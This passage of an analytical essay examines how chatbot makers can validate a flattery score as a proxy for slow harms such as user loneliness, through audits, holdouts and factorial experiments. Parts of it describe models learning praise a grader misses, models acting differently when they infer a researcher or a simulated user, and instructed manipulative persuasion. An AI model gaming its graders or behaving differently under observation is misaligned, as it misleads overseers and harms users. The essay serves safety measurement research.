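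This shows that the same relation between a proxy and an outcome can hold for very different treatments. But the proxy was almost an early measurement of the outcome, which included needing dialysis, needing a transplant, or having the kidneys' filtering rate fall below a fixed level. The proxy also took three years to measure.

Flattery is much further from loneliness. A flattering reply might make someone feel understood, which might lead them to call friends less often, which might eventually make them lonely. A product change could alter any of these links. Time spent with friends is closer to the harm, so it is more likely to remain a valid proxy across classes of product change. But to measure it, the company would have to survey people and wait for their habits to change, which would lose much of the speed that made a proxy attractive.

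### Which changes are missing from the archive

The archive may also be a poor sample of the changes the company has tried. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams typically end ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Experiments on clearly bad changes are especially likely to end early, so companies have less long-term evidence about those changes. A company that uses the proxy to recognize harmful changes is therefore assuming that it works as well for them as for beneficial ones.

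Suppose users complain whenever a change raises flattery by more than 3 points, and the company ends those experiments early. If the true effects on flattery have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, about 13 of 200 changes will have no six-month result. Suppose also that each point of flattery adds 0.005 SD of loneliness up to 3 points and 0.015 SD beyond that. For a change that raises flattery by 6 points, the company would predict from the completed experiments that loneliness will increase by 0.030 SD, but the true increase would be 0.060 SD.

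Continuing a harmful experiment just to complete the archive would be wrong, and OpenAI was right to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days. The changes missing from the archive are therefore mostly those that caused trouble early. Some slow harms will still enter it, because people may like a change that gradually isolates them and give the company no reason to stop the test.

Screening changes before an experiment creates another problem. Schultzberg shows that if a company has only tested changes with better-than-average proxy scores, the proxy can look perfect, even though one might expect the narrower range to make it look weaker. In his example, the true effects have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and the true R² is 0.6.

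After screening, the estimated proxy effects have a variance of about 0.545. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.045, and dividing by this gives an R² of about 2.4, which is impossible. The usual repair moves the estimates to the nearest possible values, which makes R² equal to 1. A different correction works if the company knows the rule it used to screen changes, but many companies may not have recorded it.

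### When a proxy becomes a target

Even a representative archive comes from a time when the company wasn't using the proxy to decide what to launch. Premise 5 is that the relation between the proxy and the harm will still hold once the company starts doing so. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

The earlier case of notifications every seven days is a simple example. In past experiments, people may have come back after a week, and again after two months, because they found the product useful. A notification on day seven brings people back that day without making the product more useful.

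*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four versions of Goodhart's law identified by Manheim and Garrabrant. All of them could affect a flattery score:

- Regressional: changes with the best scores tend to owe part of them to luck. The launch rule already allows for this by shrinking its predictions toward the average.
- Extremal: the relation is different at extreme values. Removing a little flattery might help users, while removing every kind word might make them lonelier.
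- Causal: the proxy and the harm have a common cause, such as warmth, so lowering the proxy alone doesn't reduce the harm.
- Adversarial: people game the score, as with the notifications.

### Selecting versions and training on the score

Using A/B tests to decide which changes to launch works like slow optimization. In a simple form of reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1, training reinforces whatever earned a 1 and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Similarly, a company that launches this way keeps the changes that improve its metric and discards the rest. If some changes lower the flattery score by reducing flattery and others by making flattery harder for the grader to recognize, the company will accumulate both kinds, even if nobody intends to game the score.

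A few launch decisions apply little pressure, since each is only a choice between keeping a change and rejecting it. Choosing the best of several versions applies more, but isn't necessarily harmful. In the flattery example, if the effects are normally distributed, the best of five versions will score about 2.6 points below the average and reduce loneliness by about 0.010 SD. The best of 100 will score 5.6 points below the average and reduce loneliness by about 0.022 SD.

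A few versions with extreme errors can change the result greatly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scores fades extremely slowly. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal, this correlation can become negative.

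For example, suppose one version in 100 is as flattering as before but scores 8 points lower because of a blind spot in the grader. A batch of five versions has a 5% chance of containing one, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. If the batch does contain one, that version will almost always have the best score, and the company will choose a version that doesn't help anyone.

Training directly on the proxy applies much more optimization pressure. The grader might score hundreds of thousands of replies in a single training run, and each score can push the model toward whatever the grader rewards. The model could learn a style of praise that the grader doesn't recognize and that no engineer would have thought to propose.

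*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this by tracking the true reward as a model trains harder on a proxy reward. Its main measure is how far the true reward has fallen from its peak by the end of training. A developer who could observe the true reward would stop training at the peak, but a chatbot maker would have to wait six months to find out how lonely its users had become.

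An archive of prompt edits is therefore weak evidence about the next change if engineers trained the new version with the same flattery grader used for the launch decision. Using one grader for training and a different one for launch decisions should help, although two language models may share some blind spots. It would also be prudent to treat changes trained on a flattery score as a separate class.

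### Why the evidence disappears after launch

Relying on the proxy also stops the company from noticing when the proxy fails. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the company tests only the changes that score between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. It ships higher-scoring changes without an experiment, so if those changes stop helping customers, it has no experimental results from which to tell.

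The company can't learn what share of the shipped changes are bad by collecting more data from the middle range. Schultzberg proves that the share could be anything from none to all without affecting the data the company still collects. The company can extrapolate the trend from the tested changes to the shipped ones, but it can't check whether the trend holds there.

He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, any gain on the proxy beyond 2 points made the outcome worse, as might happen if engineers had learned to game the score. The company shipped about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were bad, although its rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. Some of the affected changes still went through A/B tests because their scores were noisy, but a monitor that checked those tests for unexpected results detected the problem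 in only 1.7% of simulations.

### How audit experiments restore the evidence

The remedy is to continue measuring outcomes for a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise ship on the proxy alone. An audit works as follows:

1. Apply the launch rule and list the changes that qualify to ship.
2. Select a fixed share of them at random, such as 40%.
3. Launch these as well, but keep a random group of users on the old version until the outcome is known.
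4. Subtract the predicted effect from the measured effect, and divide by the typical size of that difference, √(v + noise variance), where v is the variance that remains around the prediction.
5. If the results are consistently worse than predicted, stop shipping on the proxy and return to testing every change.

Because the audited changes are chosen at random, they represent all the shipped ones. In Schultzberg's example, shipped changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and the audits provide a direct test of this.

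When it audited 40% of launches, the simulated company detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it began. It raised a false alarm beforehand in 2.5% of runs. Bad launches after the relation broke fell from 59 to 23 per run. Refitting the line to recent data plus the audit results was less effective, with 31 bad launches per run. After the relation broke, no rule based on the proxy alone could have kept the share of bad launches below 21%.

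Audits of slow harms take much longer. Suppose the chatbot maker considers 50 changes a year and ships any that lowers the flattery score by at least 1 point, a threshold that corresponds to a tolerance of 0.01 SD and a 10% limit. About 16 changes a year qualify, and they should reduce loneliness by 0.010 SD on average. Suppose changes in the flattery score then stop predicting changes in loneliness, and the shipped changes have no average effect on it.

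With 10,000 respondents per group, an audit result typically differs from its prediction by √(0.00012 + 0.0002), or 0.018 SD, even when nothing is wrong. Detecting a shortfall of 0.010 SD with 80% power takes

(2.8 × 0.018 / 0.010)² ≈ 25 audits

With 100,000 respondents per group, it takes about 11. Including six months for the last results to arrive, the company would need roughly this long:

| Share of launches audited | 10,000 respondents per group | 100,000 respondents per group |
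|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

The company would notice a worse failure sooner. If the shipped changes raised loneliness by 0.010 SD, the shortfall would be twice as large and the company would need only a quarter as many audits, but it still couldn't learn anything in the first six months.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably audit every launch, since it can easily keep 10,000 or even 100,000 people on an old version without delaying the release for everyone else. It could then launch based on the proxy and still measure the six-month result. If the proxy missed a harm, most users would be using the harmful version until that result came in.

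Audits of launched changes also can't show whether the company was right to reject the changes it didn't launch. To check that, it would have to give some users a version it expects to make them lonelier and leave it in place for six months. This would be hard to justify for serious harms, so the archive will probably always have the least evidence about the most harmful changes.

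## Experiments designed to test safety proxies

A company learns about its proxy slowly through audits, and only from the changes its engineers happened to make. It could learn more by designing experiments to test the proxy.

### A holdout for each change

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of policy proposals for online platforms, recommends holdouts of at least 12 months, with a new group each year. The platform would freeze the product for that group and compare the group with everyone else on retention, survey answers and measures of harm. It would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check them. The audit matters because if the company stops retraining the models that the holdout group uses, the old version gets worse with age and the new one looks misleadingly good by comparison.

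This kind of holdout is good at detecting harm that accumulates. Suppose a chatbot maker launches 50 changes in a year and each adds 0.002 SD of loneliness. With 10,000 respondents per group, separate experiments couldn't detect any of these effects, but the holdout would detect the total of 0.10 SD, which is seven standard errors from zero. However, a year of changes yields only one data point for validating a proxy.

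An archive for this purpose therefore needs a separate holdout for each change, made up of users who get every update except that one. All 50 holdouts can share one comparison group that gets everything, so the company needs only about half as many surveys. Chance differences in the shared group move all 50 estimates by the same amount. This doesn't affect how the effects vary together, but it does affect their average, so the shared group should be larger than the others. This design works for features that the company can switch off individually. To test a new model, the company has to keep the old one running.

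Everyone should answer the same loneliness questions before the change, after six months and after a year. The company could also survey a different random tenth of each group every month to find out when a harm begins. Surveying everyone monthly would tire people and might change how they use the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues list this kind of observer effect among the main weaknesses of controlled studies.

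The company should also assign each change to a class before it sees any results. An analyst who sorts the changes afterwards can usually find some grouping in which the proxy seems to work. Within each class, the company should pick changes at random from everything its engineers propose, except those it considers too dangerous to test. Otherwise it will again have an archive of changes that already looked good on the proxy.

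### Separate samples and people who leave

Scoring flattery on a fixed set of conversations keeps the noise in the scores separate from the noise in the survey. If the company prefers to grade real chats, it can get the same benefit by grading the chats of a random half of the people in each group and surveying the other half. This also protects privacy, because nobody has to reveal both their conversations and their state of mind.

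The survey has to include people who have stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise a change that drives lonely users away would seem to reduce loneliness. Lonely users who ignore the survey would bias the result in the same way. The company should therefore compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who have left. Some won't reply, but the company can track down a random tenth of those people and count each of them ten times.

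Even a well-funded study can lose most of its participants. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new ranking algorithms for social media over six months. Of the 17,095 people who installed the study's browser extension, 3,739 answered the final survey. The people who dropped out didn't differ significantly from the final sample, but the researchers could check only the traits they had measured.

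### Varying several behaviors independently

A factorial experiment separates the effects of behaviors that teams may add together, such as flattery and warmth, by testing every combination. In this invented example, the numbers are effects on loneliness in SD units, relative to the version with less of both:

| | Less flattery | More flattery |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooler tone** | 0 | +0.020 |
| **Warmer tone** | +0.030 | +0.050 |

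The effect of flattery is the difference between the column averages, 0.035 − 0.015 = 0.020 SD. A company that had tested only the top-left and bottom-right versions would have attributed the whole 0.050 SD difference to flattery and overestimated the slope by a factor of 2.5.

The company makes premise 3 true for warmth by assigning warmth independently of flattery, but it can't do the same for behaviors it hasn't thought to vary. Future releases may still combine warmth and flattery, so the company should measure warmth as a second proxy and add its predicted effect to that of flattery.

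Factorial experiments also need fewer participants than separate experiments. The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, topic and memory at once, in 20 combinations. Nearly all of its roughly 2,000 participants counted towards each of the three comparisons, so three separate experiments of the same precision would have needed about three times as many people in total.

The company has to check that it is varying the behaviors independently. Steering the model toward warmth in that trial also made it more sycophantic, so a design that crossed warmth with flattery would need a way to hold one steady while changing the other. A small pilot in which people rate both qualities would show whether this had worked.

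### From a dose-response curve to an ordinary update

The effect of an ordinary update may be too small to detect, so the company could steer the model to several levels of flattery, measure users' loneliness at each level, and plot a dose-response curve.

Steering has practical advantages over written instructions. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style, the steered model's warmth score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given only written instructions. They also ran a pilot with 297 people, who perceived the model as steadily warmer as the steering strength increased and found its replies about equally coherent.

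The difficulty is getting from strong doses to weak ones. Suppose the company adds 20 points of flattery and finds that loneliness rises by 0.060 SD. Three curves that fit this result give very different predictions for a 2-point update:

| Shape of the curve | Effect of 2 points | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.006 SD | 0.030 SD | 0.060 SD |
| Slow start (proportional to the square of the dose) | 0.0006 SD | 0.015 SD | 0.060 SD |
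| Fast start (levels off at higher doses) | 0.024 SD | 0.051 SD | 0.060 SD |

The predictions for the update differ by a factor of 40. Adding a group at 10 points would give the company about an 80% chance of distinguishing the straight line from the slow start, if each group had 10,000 respondents and starting scores correlated at 0.9 with later ones. But the company would still have no data below 10 points, where the curve could bend again.

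The company needs to know the slope around the chatbot's current version, so it should choose doses on both sides of that version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and a line drawn from the coldest version to the warmest would have missed that peak.

Extending the curve to ordinary updates requires two more assumptions. Steered flattery must affect people the same way as flattery from a new prompt or new training data, and steering must not change anything else that matters, such as accuracy. Kirk and colleagues tested the second assumption on 12 standard benchmarks. Over the range used in the trial, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, though sycophancy was an exception.

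The slope of the curve doesn't depend on which features the company's teams usually combine. But the company still needs an archive of real changes to estimate how much the other parts of a typical release add or subtract.

### Steinhardt's two-step alternative

Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, calls for tests of how AI affects people's minds in both the short and the long term. In the discussion of that post, Steinhardt sketches a method that doesn't need an archive:

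1. Estimate how a behavior affects people, using existing psychology, longitudinal studies and the intuition of experts.
2. Estimate how often a model shows the behavior, using simulated users.
3. Use longitudinal studies to check that the two estimates combine as expected.

In the flattery example, the first step might yield 0.005 SD of loneliness per point of flattery, and the second might show that a new model lowers flattery by 2 points. The new model's predicted effect on loneliness is then 0.005 × −2 = −0.010 SD.

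The appeal is that researchers can reuse the result of the first step for every new model. Simulations also allow them to compare models on equal terms without having users of their own. The two methods depend on different assumptions:

| | Two-step method | Effect covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | A few long studies, plus simulations of each model | Dozens of long experiments or more |
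| Effect of flattery on people | The same in the new product as in the studies | The same for all changes in a class |
| Other effects of a change | Absent, or estimated separately | Allowed if unrelated to the effect on flattery |
| Margin of error | Leaves out any other effects | Includes their usual spread |

The two-step method is the better choice when companies have few long experiments, as they do now. But a release can affect loneliness through behaviors that nobody simulated, and the method doesn't estimate how large those effects usually are.

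Some evidence already exists on whether the two steps combine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro without knowing that it was trying to persuade them of something. When the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one. When they told it only to persuade, 8.8% did.

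Both versions changed people's views on policy more than written cards did, but their effects didn't differ significantly. Multiplying the frequency of manipulation by a fixed effect would have predicted a clear difference. The comparison is an imperfect test of the method, since honest arguments also persuade people and may account for most of the effect in both versions. The experiment also measured views immediately after a conversation, whereas a slow harm might depend more on repetition.

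The simulations can also be wrong. In the same study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) found that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organizations. A model might also treat a simulated user differently from an ordinary customer.

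Steinhardt responds to doubts about long simulations by arguing that the second step needs only short ones, because real people supply the evidence on long-term effects. This works if the model behaves the same way in the sixth month as in the first week. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which accumulated conversation alone led models to give delusional replies. If a chatbot also flatters users more as it learns more about them, short simulations will underestimate the flattery.

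Steinhardt also warns that an unscrupulous company could use the simulations to find behaviors that get the short-term responses it wants from people. He thinks they would add little to what such a company can already do by experimenting on its own users, and would help outside evaluators more. That seems right for the simulations, but the studies in the first step may be easier to misuse, because a curve showing which level of warmth makes people most attached would be just as useful to a company that wants attachment.

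### Why refuting a proxy takes fewer experiments

One long experiment can be enough to show that a proxy is bad. Suppose the company expects each point of flattery to add 0.005 SD of loneliness, and it tests a version with 10 points less flattery. Loneliness should fall by 0.050 SD. The typical error in this prediction is about 0.012 SD, given the usual scatter between changes and the noise in a survey of 10,000 people per group, adjusted for starting scores. If loneliness instead rises by 0.010 SD, the prediction is off by 0.060 SD, five times the typical error, and the company should stop relying on flattery scores for changes of that class.

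The experiment has to be sound before its result can count against the proxy. Human labels should confirm that flattery fell, and the survey must be large enough and late enough to detect the predicted effect, because finding no effect in a small study is very weak evidence against the proxy.

A success is much weaker evidence. If loneliness falls by 0.050 SD as predicted, that may be because the new version was also more accurate, and the next change might not improve accuracy. Suppose the proxy is wrong on a share p of changes. The chance that it is right on all of k randomly chosen changes is (1 − p)^k. To be 95% confident that p is below one in ten, the company needs 29 successes without a failure, and to be as confident that p is below one in a hundred, it needs 299.

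It therefore makes sense to start by trying to refute proxies. The company can measure dozens of candidates in the same few experiments and discard those that fail badly. But some will survive by luck. If 40 worthless proxies each have an even chance of predicting the direction of the effect in any one experiment, about five will be right in all three of three experiments. The company should test the survivors on new changes before it trusts any of them.

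### Keeping people on a version that may harm them

To find out whether flattery makes people lonelier, the company has to give some users more of it than others. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, most people in holdout groups never learn that they are in one. This may be acceptable for testing the color of a button, but it's hard to defend when the company suspects that one version is harmful. For such experiments, the company should recruit volunteers who know the risk and agree to random assignment, even though they may differ from other users. Because the experiment lasts months, the volunteers should also be able to change their minds about what data they share, which Mitchell and colleagues call dynamic consent.

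Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible. They avoided this by asking people to choose between invented food supplements and investment funds, and told them the truth afterwards. That solution doesn't work for a study of loneliness, because the outcome is itself the harm. Kirk and colleagues instead limited the risk by getting ethics approval, giving participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and providing educational material every week.

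A stopping rule should say in advance how much harm will end the experiment, and people who aren't responsible for the product's success should apply it. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks of accumulating data, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. This is tolerable in a safety experiment, since a false alarm only ends the experiment early. The company should keep surveying people after the experiment stops, so that the most harmful changes aren't missing from the archive. It also needs a way to withdraw individuals who are getting worse, because a rule based on averages won't detect them.

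The company can avoid much of the problem by randomizing protections instead of risks. The control group keeps the current chatbot and the other group gets a version that flatters less, so nobody receives more flattery than they would have anyway. If one reply in ten is flattering now, the experiment can reduce flattery by at most 10 percentage points. That is half the change in an experiment that adds 20 points, so if the effect is proportional to the change, the company needs four times as many people to detect it as reliably.

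A company can also offer a less flattering mode to a random half of users and let them decide whether to use it. This respects people's choices, but if only a fifth of them accept, the average effect is a fifth as large and the company needs 25 times as many users to detect it.

Protections, such as making a chatbot colder, can also do harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Companies also shouldn't withhold a protection once they have good evidence that it works. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would let platforms give the holdout group any change meant specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm. That is the right priority, but it means platforms can't use the holdout to measure the effects of those changes.

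### Who holds the data

AI companies own most of the records of how people use chatbots over months and years, and outside researchers can see little of them. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by regulators request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reported on May 20 that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained access.

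The law covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of these very large services, or is part of one. Even a successful request can produce only data that the company has, which won't include users' answers about loneliness if the company never asked them.

They have several other options, each with a serious gap:

| Source of evidence | What researchers get | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that users donate | Real conversations over long periods | Random assignment |
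| A chatbot built on an open model | Full control over its behavior | People's use of their usual chatbot |
| A browser extension | Random assignment on a real service | Use of mobile apps |
| Published holdout results | Long-term effects on a company's own users | Effects of individual changes |

A browser extension is the most promising way to build an archive without a company's help. Stray and colleagues used one to reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X as people browsed. With participants' consent, they tested five ranking algorithms at once against the platforms' own. Taken together, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two US parties by about 0.03 SD and had no detectable effect on well-being. An extension for chatbots could rewrite replies to reduce flattery before the user sees them.

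In six months, the researchers obtained five data points of the kind an archive needs, although all five share one control group. Each estimate is imprecise. If the final survey's respondents were spread evenly, about 550 people per algorithm answered it, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05 SD before adjusting for starting scores. With an experiment of this size, an outside group could refute a proxy that predicts large effects, but it would need far more participants and many more algorithms to validate one.
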